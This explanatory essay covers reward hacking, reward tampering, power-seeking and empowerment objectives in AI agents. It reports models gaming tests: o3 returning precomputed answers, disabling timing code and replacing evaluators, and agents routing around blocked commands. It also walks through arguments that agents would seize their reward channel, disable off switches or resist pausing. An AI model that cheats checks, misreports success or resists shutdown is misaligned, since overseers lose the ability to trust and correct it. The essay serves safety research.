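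When thirst doesn't limit an animal's options, a homeostatic agent will still drink, but Ringstrom and Schrater's agent has no reason to. Suppose an animal could spend an hour either slightly thirsty or refreshed, with the same options before and afterwards. If it reliably chose to be refreshed, homeostatic reward would explain the choice and empowerment would not. None of the experiments above offered that choice, because the water or food always both relieved a need and helped sustain life.

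## Would removing the reward signal remove reward hacking?

A homeostatic reward runs out once the body reaches its ideal state, which limits what an agent can gain by exploiting it. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) found that this limit did not prevent reward hacking in two small tasks. The study used a standard reinforcement learning method to train agents on an internal need signal with a provable cap on its total. The agents ended their episodes with their needs relieved and the task unsolved, although solving it was the best policy at every setting tested.

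Reward hacking means scoring well on the measured objective in a way its designers did not intend. The agent may exploit a measurement that captures the task badly, or it may interfere with the measurement itself, which researchers call wireheading. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) argues that a bad measurement calls for a better one, while wireheading calls for a design in which the agent can't control its own reward. Removing the reward signal would seem to be the most thorough design of that sort, but it is less obvious that this would help with bad measurements.

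### Where reward enters current AI systems

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. Developers then usually train it further with reinforcement learning. For conversation, people rate or compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the language model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. For mathematics and programming, a computer can check the work, for example by running tests on code, and the result serves as the reward.

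Ratings and tests are both proxies for what developers want. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, describes how OpenAI tried to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" persona using a reward model that happened to score responses higher if they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The trained model began mentioning them, OpenAI used its responses to train later models, and several versions became fixated on goblins.

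### Cheating on programming tasks

More serious examples come from programming. METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI models can do, tested OpenAI's model o3 before its release. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. o3's program found the correct answer that the scoring code had already computed and returned it. The program also disabled a function that the scoring code needed to measure the running time. In another task, o3 replaced the evaluator with a version that always reported success.

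METR found cheating in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and on one of those tasks o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could see the whole scoring function, though the tasks were also harder. The true rates may be higher, since METR inspected only runs with suspiciously high scores, runs that another model had flagged, and all the runs on a few tasks where it had already found cheating.

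o3 didn't simply misunderstand what people wanted. After it had planned the trick with the graphics chip, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. METR also added various instructions to one RE-Bench task and ran each version 20 times. Rogero reproduces the results:

| Added instruction | Runs in which o3 planned to cheat |
|---|---|
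| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

A difference of ten points is only two runs, so the instructions may have had no effect. METR acknowledges that o3 may also have treated the Alzheimer's story as contrived. But METR knows of only one comparable case among the people who tried its tasks, even though they earned more money for higher scores.

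Newer models still cheat. According to Rogero, METR reported in 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. The software company Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on programming problems, and the auditor judged that 63% of the successful solutions came from finding a known answer. Studies have produced conflicting results on whether more capable models cheat more often.

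METR points out that its evaluations don't give the model any reward. It infers that o3 learned to cheat during training, where cheating was rewarded, and then did the same on similar tasks. Removing the reward signal after training would therefore not prevent the cheating.

Avoiding reinforcement learning from the start would not always be enough either. Rogero cites a study in which researchers trained a model on labelled chest scans to detect pneumonia. The model learned to recognise scans from hospitals where pneumonia was more common, and did much worse on unfamiliar scans. It learned this shortcut from the labels, without a reward signal in the sense of a number to accumulate over time.

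### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

Even if o3 learned to cheat because cheating earned reward, it may not want reward. Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and that the resulting agent may care about something other than reward. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it would reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. A robot trained with a reward for eating pizza would fit this definition only if it reliably chose getting the reward without eating pizza over eating pizza without getting the reward.

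Turner argues in a later post on his website, TurnTrout, that the cheating seen so far consists almost entirely of finding unintended ways to satisfy a specification, such as writing the tests' expected answers into the program. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead Claude, step by step, into modifying its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

That result is good evidence against a strong drive to tamper with reward, but a model could still choose ordinary actions to get reward. Turner accepts that nobody has a reliable test for this, because different motives can produce the same behaviour. o3's replacement evaluator also complicates his argument, because if a similar evaluator supplied the reward during training, replacing it would be very close to tampering with the reward.

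Turner limited his original claim to methods that adjust a policy directly from reward, without a world model. Critics reply that even these methods can produce a network that has learned to plan for reward internally. Language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, and reinforcement learning could then strengthen a tendency to seek it. For this reason, Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, but he still predicts that standard training won't produce it unprompted.

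A 2026 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which Rogero summarises, suggests that the difference may be narrowing. The researchers trained o3 to hold certain beliefs about what users and developers preferred and what the grading program rewarded, then observed what it did when people's instructions conflicted with the grader. It strongly favoured the grader, increasingly so as training progressed. A model that favours the grader is following the source of its reward more closely than the task, though this is not the same as seizing control of the grader.

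Replacing the reward signal with an explicit goal function would not by itself help with a model that has learned to make tests pass, because that model already behaves like an agent with a badly chosen goal function. A model that pursues reward has a further reason to interfere with whatever supplies the reward, and an agent without a reward signal might lack that reason.

### The box and the camera

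*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently capable agent would interfere with how its reward is provided. The paper imagines a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as a reward. From its experience, the agent can't tell whether its reward is the number on the box or the number the camera sees. To test which is true, it could hold a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward would match the paper, so it would abandon the box theory and concentrate on what the camera sees.

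In an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen sets out the six premises behind this conclusion:

- Hypotheses: the agent is at least as good as people at working out where its reward might come from.
- Planning: it plans rationally under uncertainty, and understands when information is worth paying for.
- Plausibility: it doesn't start out regarding the box theory as far more likely than the camera theory.
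- Cost: it can test the theories cheaply.
- Opportunity: its actions are varied enough that some plan would give it lasting control over its reward.
- Superiority: it can beat less capable opponents, including people who try to stop it.

A small calculation shows how the premises about planning, plausibility and cost work together. Suppose the agent earns 0.6 per step by improving the world and would earn 1 per step by controlling the camera. It gives the camera theory a probability p, it has N steps left, and the test would cost it 5 units of reward. Testing is worthwhile if

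p × (1 − 0.6) × N > 5.

The agent should run the test if it has more than 25 steps left when p is ½, or more than 12.5 billion when p is one in a billion. Cohen thinks a chess program is in the second situation, because "winning earns reward" is much simpler than a theory about a computer on Earth that simulates chess and could be tampered with. An agent that counts only its next five rewards wouldn't run the test even if it were certain of the camera theory, since it could gain at most 2 units. Cohen has also designed an agent that violates the planning premise, so he doesn't regard the outcome as inevitable.

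Engineers might try to teach the agent the difference by covering the camera during training and pressing a button to signal that the reward doesn't count. But the agent could adopt the theory that its reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button. This theory is slightly more complicated than the original and fits everything the agent has observed. Cohen thinks researchers might make such theories too complicated for an agent to give much weight to, but he doesn't claim to know how.

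Another objection, based on Turner's distinction, is that the agent might not care about reward at all. Cohen responds with the example of an agent that has to master one unfamiliar video game after another. It can't know in advance what counts as success, so it has to treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what to do. Cohen argues that this amounts to maximising reward, whatever the agent's deeper motive. Critics reply that a player can learn the aim of a game from the score without wanting a score obtained by cheating. Their objection is reasonable, and Cohen's argument applies most clearly to agents for which the observed score defines success rather than just giving clues about it.

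### An agent with no reward to intercept

Ringstrom and Schrater's planner starts with a goal function and doesn't have to discover its goal from rewards, so it has no box theory or camera theory to test. The premises about hypotheses and plausibility therefore don't apply. The others still hold for a capable planner, which could run experiments that take little effort and might try to stop people from shutting the door.

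The agent could still tamper with its goal function or with the information that goes into it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) distinguishes the same two kinds of tampering for rewards. Suppose an agent whose goal is to open a door could rewrite its goal function to count a shut door as open. If it judges this plan by its current goal function, the plan scores 0, because the door stays shut. An agent that judges plans this way has no reason to rewrite its goal function.

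The inputs are harder to protect. If the world model treats the door and the camera image as separate, taping a photograph of an open door over the camera doesn't achieve the goal "door open". But if a designer defined "door open" by what the camera shows, the photograph does achieve it. The same could happen if the agent learned the meaning of "door open" from labelled images, because the labels fit both an open door and a picture of one. Cohen and colleagues conclude that their idealised agent can never separate a message about its goal from what the message refers to, and the labels are also messages of this kind.

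A reward-based agent can have the same protection if it has the complete reward function, as Jin and colleagues' agent does in its planning phase. Both agents have this protection because they compute the objective from a model of the world instead of waiting for a signal.

This protection requires someone to write the function. Cohen says he knows of no clear way to turn a sentence such as "make the world better" into a program that chooses actions accordingly. A designer can do it for a door in a gridworld, where each state already specifies whether the door is open.

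### "All tests pass" as a goal

A goal function is also a measurement. Suppose an agent must repair a program, and its goal function gives a probability of 1 when all the tests pass. The agent predicts that an honest repair has a 70% chance of making them pass, and that editing the tests has a 99% chance. A planner that maximises feasibility will edit the tests. Even if both plans were certain to work, the planner would break the tie by choosing the faster one, which would probably still be editing the tests.

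The designer can add a constraint against editing them. In Ringstrom and Schrater's framework, separate constraint functions multiply:

c(s, a) = c₁(s, a) × c₂(s, a) × …

Each factor is the probability that an action does not break a particular constraint, so a single 0 rules the action out. The designer can add a constraint without changing the others. But omitting a constraint has the same effect as setting its factor to 1, so the agent is free to do whatever the constraint would have forbidden. If the designer protects only the test files, the agent could replace the evaluator. If she also protects the evaluator, the agent could change what "equal" means when the program compares answers, as o3 did in one of METR's tasks.

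Developers of language models have the same difficulty with lists of forbidden actions. Rogero reports that when the team behind the Qwen models blocked certain actions on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, its agents tried other commands to get around the block. Hiding the tests doesn't solve the problem either. According to Rogero, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests.

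A better goal would be "the program works", but then someone has to decide which states of the world count as a working program. Tests are popular because they are much easier to write than that definition.

Constraints also depend on the world model. Suppose the planner predicts a 1% chance that a plan will delete a customer's records. Its model omits an automatic clean-up process that independently deletes them 20% of the time when the agent follows this plan. The true risk is

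1 − 0.99 × 0.80 ≈ 21%.

Searching through more plans can make such errors worse. The planner chooses the plan that looks best, and a plan can look best because the model fails to predict something that would go wrong.

### Failure probabilities and verification

Despite these problems, a separate record of failure is valuable. Suppose one plan succeeds 94% of the time, breaks a constraint 4% of the time and gets stuck 2% of the time. Another succeeds 90% of the time, gets stuck 10% of the time and never breaks a constraint. With a reward of 1 for success, −1 for breaking a constraint and 0 for getting stuck, both plans have a value of 0.90. Ringstrom and Schrater's option kernels would show the 4% separately, so a person could reject the first plan before the agent starts.

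Joining the kernels also reveals risks that build up across steps. If each of a plan's 20 steps has an independent 1% chance of breaking a constraint, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%. An overseer who approved each step separately could easily miss this.

Ringstrom and Schrater's planner also ends an option when the agent enters a state from which it can't reach the goal. That could be useful because, as Rogero notes, models may cheat more severely when stuck. A planner that found no legitimate way to finish could stop and report this. But if its world model included a way to replace the evaluator and no constraint ruled it out, the planner would classify the goal as feasible and continue.

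An explicit goal is also easier to correct. Training on a flawed reward can change how a model behaves elsewhere. Rogero describes Anthropic's finding that models that learned to reward hack became much more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. METR warns that penalising detected cheating may teach a model to hide it, and suggests repairing the scoring function instead. If a planner edits the tests because its goal function allows it, a designer can change the function, and the next plan will follow the new version. The designer doesn't have to train away a habit of cheating, as long as the planner's options and world model didn't come from training that rewarded cheating.

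People can read the goal function before the agent acts, but they can't determine a trained network's goals from the reward used to train it. Writing the goal in a prompt doesn't provide the same assurance, since o3 usually planned to cheat even when METR told it in plain English not to.

Ringstrom and Schrater connect their work with calls to verify that AI systems will satisfy their constraints throughout a whole world model. Proposals for "guaranteed safe AI" similarly combine a world model, a precise description of what counts as safe, and a procedure for proving that the system's behaviour meets that description, perhaps with a stated probability of failure. Option kernels could supply the probabilities for such a procedure. The proof would still apply to the model, and would protect people only as far as the model matched the world and the safety description included what mattered to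 them.

Capable agents may already contain part of what a verifier needs. Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025), in *General agents need world models*, prove that any agent that can generalise to multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that this model can be extracted from the agent's policy. The model must become more accurate as the agent performs better or achieves more complex goals. An extracted model would predict the outcomes of an action, but people would still have to decide which outcomes are unacceptable.

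Using language models as world models is at an early stage. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) lists obstacles such as the cost of querying a language model and the mismatch between text and what a robot senses. Ringstrom and Schrater's gridworld demonstrations don't show that their planner works for a language-model agent, or that using it would make such an agent cheat less.

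## Agents that seek options: power, self-preservation and helping people

A planner whose goal is to open a door is finished once the door is open. An agent that values its own options has no such stopping point, because it can always benefit from another tool. It also loses all its empowerment if somebody switches it off, and Ringstrom used this to build self-preservation into his agent. Ji and colleagues found that their agents gathered materials and dodged enemies without any reward for doing so.

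The same motive is less desirable when the agent's operators are the threat to its options. Suppose an agent has 3 bits of empowerment, and there is a 10% chance that its operators will switch it off before its plan ends. Its expected empowerment at the end is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 bits. Disabling the switch would raise this to 3 bits, so by its own objective the agent should disable it unless the attempt would reduce its empowerment by more than 0.3 bits. This incentive can arise without any fear of death or resentment of the operators, as long as the agent's world model includes the switch and its plans are long enough for the switch to matter.

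### Power as a means

Some researchers have long suspected that agents with ordinary goals would behave this way too, because most goals are easier to reach with more resources. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this suspicion into a theorem. They define the power of a state as the reward that an agent could get from there onwards, averaged over many possible reward functions:

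POWER(s) = [(1 − γ) / γ] × E[ V*(s) − R(s) ]

Here R is a reward function, V*(s) is the value of s under the best policy for R, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer change. The factor in front turns a discounted total into an average per step.

For example, suppose an agent must choose between two paths. The left path leads to a single room that the agent can never leave. The right path leads to a hall with two more rooms, and the agent must pick one and stay there. If each room gives a fixed reward per step, drawn at random between 0 and 1, the left-hand room gives ½ on average. From the hall, the agent can choose the better of two rooms, which gives ⅔ on average. The agent therefore has more power in the hall, and going right is the power-seeking action.

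Suppose the three rooms have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. The best room is on the right in four of the six possible orders, so a patient agent should go right in those four. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. They take any reward function and consider every way of rearranging its values among the states. If the agent's possible futures on the right include a copy of those on the left, going right is optimal for at least as many rearrangements as going left.

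Shutdown fits this pattern if the agent can't leave the "off" state. Suppose a patient agent could instead settle in any of 1,000 other states, and every state gives a different reward. "Off" is then the best place to end up in only one of every 1,001 rearrangements of the rewards.

With ordinary discounting, the copy has to match step by step, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that few environments are regular enough for this. The theorem covers many more environments if the agent maximises its average reward over unlimited time, because then only the states where it can remain matter. They apply this version to Pac-Man, where a dead player is stuck on the final screen but a living one can still reach thousands of other situations. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most reward functions, even though most of them look nothing like the game's score.

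These results don't establish how often a trained system will seek power. The theorem covers agents that see the whole state and act perfectly, and it gives every rearrangement of the rewards the same weight. Designers don't choose rewards that way, and a careful designer might find one of the few that favour the off state. Turner and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They expect their conclusions to extend to imperfect agents but don't prove it. Turner's later essay *Reward is not the optimization target* further weakens the connection between the theorem and trained systems, because a network that doesn't pursue its training reward may behave quite differently from the best policy for that reward.

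Defining power by the best possible policy also overstates how much of it an agent has. Some policy picks the winning lottery numbers, so anyone who can buy a ticket would count as having the power to win. Turner and colleagues suggest using the best policy the agent knows about instead.

Seeking power can waste time, even for a perfect agent. Suppose an agent can enter a lobby, where it may stay or continue through a hall to either of two rooms. It can also take a side door straight into the hall. The lobby has a power of ¾, because it offers three places to stay, while the hall has a power of ⅔. But going through the lobby wastes a step unless it's the best place to stay, so the side door is better for two thirds of reward functions. Turner and colleagues give a small environment with the same numbers. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) repeats the counterexample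 with the caption that power-seeking is "not necessarily convergently instrumental", meaning that it doesn't always help with most goals.

### Control as the aim

For an agent that maximises reward, power is useful only if it leads to more reward. If the task ends when the door opens, the agent has no reason to resist shutdown afterwards. A designer can also change what the agent seeks by changing the reward. But for an agent that maximises its own empowerment, the off state is worth 0 bits whatever the task, so its incentive to avoid shutdown doesn't depend on the choice of reward.

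Power and empowerment can also give different measures of how much control a state provides. Suppose a traveller stops in one of two towns for lunch and then in one of two other towns for the night. On one map, each lunch town has a road to only one overnight town, a different one in each case. On another, every lunch town has roads to both overnight towns. Empowerment is 1 bit on both maps, whether measured one or two steps ahead, because the traveller can reach two towns each time. But the second map allows four journeys and the first only two. A traveller who cares about both lunch and the hotel is better off with the second map, and power is higher there. Turner and colleagues note that empowerment could be changed to capture this difference by counting whole journeys instead of final states.

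Turner and colleagues say that nobody yet understands formally when an agent with more power leaves people with less power.

### Measuring control in language-model agents

If control can become a danger, it would help to measure how much of it an AI system has. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, do this from records of what agents did, without using their task scores. They estimate effective empowerment, which counts only the choices an agent actually makes. It is the average of

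log₂ [ P(later state | present state, action) / P(later state | present state) ].

An action that doubles the probability of the state that follows scores 1 bit, and an action that makes no difference scores 0.

The probabilities are hard to estimate by counting when observations are text, because "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" describe the same state. Song and colleagues convert each piece of text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings. They then train two networks to recognise later observations, one from the present observation alone and the other from the present observation and the action. The difference between the networks' scores estimates the logarithm above. In small puzzles where they could calculate the true values, the rank correlation between the estimates and those values was 0.80 to 0.94, where 1 means exactly the same order.

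They then tested four models on WebArena, a set of realistic websites for testing agents. On three of the four kinds of site, models with more effective empowerment also earned more reward, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. Across all sites, the correlation was only 0.39. On τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, it was 0.71, but this came from just three models in two domains. Measures based only on the variety of an agent's actions or states did worse on both benchmarks.

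The exceptions show what the empowerment estimate does not measure. On the shopping site, the agents could navigate well enough but may have had trouble reasoning about prices. On the Reddit-like site, 40% of one model's runs left the test server for the real internet, which raised its empowerment without helping with the task. In the retail half of τ-bench, where every model failed more than 90% of the tasks, small models invented invalid commands and received a wide variety of error messages, which the estimate counted as control.

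Song and colleagues also looked for moments when an agent gains access to something. They changed one site so that agents had to find a username and password on a hidden page. GPT-4o logged in during 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, clearly higher than the −0.094 for invalid ones. The negative score is an approximation error, since true mutual information can't be negative. The difference between valid and invalid usernames alone was not statistically significant, perhaps because a username is useless without the right password.

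A monitor based on this method could flag a sudden gain in control without a list of forbidden actions. But it couldn't tell whether the gain was legitimate. The agents in this test, for example, had to log in to do their job. Song and colleagues add that the measure doesn't capture indirect influence over what others believe or decide, so an agent that gained power by persuading people might not trigger the monitor.

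### Assistants that empower people

Some researchers want AI systems to maximise people's empowerment instead of their own. An assistant often doesn't know what a person is trying to do, and it can get in the way if it guesses wrong. But it can still open doors and clear paths that would be useful for many goals. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) trained assistants this way and reported the first successful use of the idea with real people. Exact empowerment took too long to compute, so they used a faster substitute that simulates the person moving at random and measures how widely the end points vary. Their assistant did not outperform one that knew the person's goal.

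The substitute worked poorly in larger environments. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) replaced it with the person's effective empowerment, estimated with the pair of networks that Song and colleagues later adapted. If a box blocks the right-hand path, the person ends up in the same place whether she chooses left or right. An assistant that moves the box can give her a full bit of empowerment. The assistant is trained by reinforcement learning with this estimate as its reward, so it still uses a reward, but nobody has to specify or infer what the person wants.

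They compared the methods in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, where the assistant helped a simulated person who had learned by imitation. The scores are the rewards for preparing dishes:

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the person's reward | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
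| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method outperformed every competing method in all three kitchens. But an assistant that acted at random was the best competitor in the cramped room and about as good as any in the remaining two, so the competing methods were weak baselines. The new method improved on the random assistant by 21% to 40%.

Myers and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the person's average reward that grows with the square root of her effective empowerment. They assume that she looks far ahead, can reach every state, and is equally likely to want any of them, although real people are much more likely to want some states than others.

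Effective empowerment gives no credit for television channels that nobody watches, but it also gives a person a score of 0 bits if she always does the same thing in a given state, because knowing her action then adds no information about the future. The assistant therefore gets no credit for removing obstacles for somebody who knows exactly where she is going, and could even raise the score by making her hesitate.

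### A coding assistant that knows when to stop

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, use predictability instead. When a programmer writes routine code, the next lines are easy to predict, so typing them gives her little influence over the program. An assistant should therefore write the routine part and stop where she has a real choice to make.

Their method, Empower, takes an existing program, cuts it off at a random point, and asks a language model how likely each possible continuation is. It keeps the longest stretch of the original program for which

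−log₂ P(continuation | program so far) < η.

With η at 0.32, the whole stretch must have a probability of at least about 0.80. If the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.3, the first three together have a probability of 0.81, and adding the fourth would lower it to 0.24. The assistant therefore learns to write three pieces and stop. It learns by imitating the selected text, without a reward signal or human ratings. Another language model, Gemma 3, wrote the programs when it attempted 4,138 programming problems.

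Gemma 3 also simulated the programmer. In these simulations, one small assistant trained with Empower more than doubled the share of problems solved compared with the best alternative. Ellis and colleagues then asked 18 people to try Empower and an untrained model limited to short suggestions, without telling them which was which. Fourteen of them (78%) said they would enjoy using Empower more.

| | Empower | Untrained model |
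|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

People accepted a larger share of Empower's suggestions but fewer in total, about 17 each compared with 21. They seem to have liked an assistant that interrupted less. The study can't show whether the theory of empowerment was responsible, because a model trained in some other way to make short, confident suggestions might have done as well. The study set η to 4, which allows continuations with a probability as low as 1/16, so the assistant's suggestions could go well beyond the obvious.

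The connection with empowerment is also loose. The unpredictability of a person's next action is an upper limit on her effective empowerment, so predictable text can't give her much control, but unpredictable text may not either. A programmer's choice of variable name, for example, is hard to predict but rarely affects what the program does. Empower doesn't measure whether a choice has consequences. Ellis and colleagues note that somebody could train an assistant to empower itself, which would make it a general power-seeker, but they argue that their own method doesn't pose this risk.

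### When someone else is in the room

Helping one person can get in the way of another. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, placed a user, a bystander and an assistant in five-by-five gridworlds with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander were simple programs that walked to their own goals. One version of the assistant learned to maximise the user's effective empowerment three steps ahead, and the other to help the user reach a goal. Yang and colleagues then measured the bystander's effective empowerment and compared it with what the bystander had when the assistant acted at random. They tried 100 layouts for each set of abilities. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment:

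| What the assistant can do | Empowering the user | Pursuing the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The ability to freeze the bystander made the largest difference. The goal-pursuing assistant froze the bystander whenever it moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that the empowering assistant had less reason to do this, because it already calculated as if the bystander would move at random. An empowerment objective was safer for bystanders than a goal, at least when the assistant was powerful, but it still harmed them in more than a quarter of layouts. In one, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the episode.

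Some of these losses depend on the choice of comparison. In one layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left it there because freeing it never helped the user. This counts as disempowerment when compared with a random assistant, which would sometimes have moved the box, but not when compared with having no assistant.

An obvious remedy is to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tested this in 106 layouts where the ordinary empowering assistant had harmed the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and didn't change significantly in the rest. The bystander also earned more reward, but the user earned significantly less. They gave both people equal weight and point out that there is no correct answer about whom to put first.

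### Whose options, and for what?

Adding up bits across people involves a decision about fairness. Suppose one person can choose among 16 futures and another has only one, for a total of 4 + 0 = 4 bits. If each could choose among four futures instead, the total would also be 2 + 2 = 4 bits. An assistant that maximises the sum would rate these arrangements equally, although most people would not. Myers and colleagues also warn that anyone could reverse the sign of the objective and use it to take options away from political opponents.

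Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, apply the idea to people in general, proposing that AI systems base their decisions on aggregate long-term human power. From an analysis of simple situations and a gridworld experiment, they conclude that such systems might be safer than those that maximise an external reward. They expect these systems to accept correction and to ask for confirmation before causing irreversible changes.

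However, they report that such a system might manipulate what people believe, shift power from some people to others, or refuse to let people pause it. They argue that these effects may not be undesirable, since the system would cause them only when doing so increases aggregate human power.

A system that empowers people might keep its off switch working but discourage them from using it. Suppose a person can reach 32 futures while the system is running and eight others if she switches it off. With a working switch, she has log₂ 40 ≈ 5.3 bits of empowerment, compared with 5 bits if the system disables it, so the system should leave the switch working. But once she presses it, she has only 3 bits, so a system that also cares about her later empowerment would prefer that she didn't press it.

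If the system's calculation is wrong, refusing to pause would remove the easiest way to correct it. Heitzig and Potham themselves warn that faulty training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate world models, particularly of how people behave. They call for tests with real people in large environments. Until researchers have done those tests, an exception to human control seems hard to justify.

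Maximising options can fail even a single user, because people often want a particular outcome more than they want options. Song and colleagues observe that one strong job offer can be worth more in a salary negotiation than several poor ones. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child and then has far fewer choices of where to go on holiday. An assistant that maximised the parents' options might try to talk them out of having the child. People also give up options on purpose, for instance by asking a friend to hide their cigarettes.

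Empowering people is still a reasonable aim when the assistant doesn't know what they want, especially if its actions are easy to undo. When a person has said what she wants, the assistant should help her get it, even if that leaves her with fewer options.
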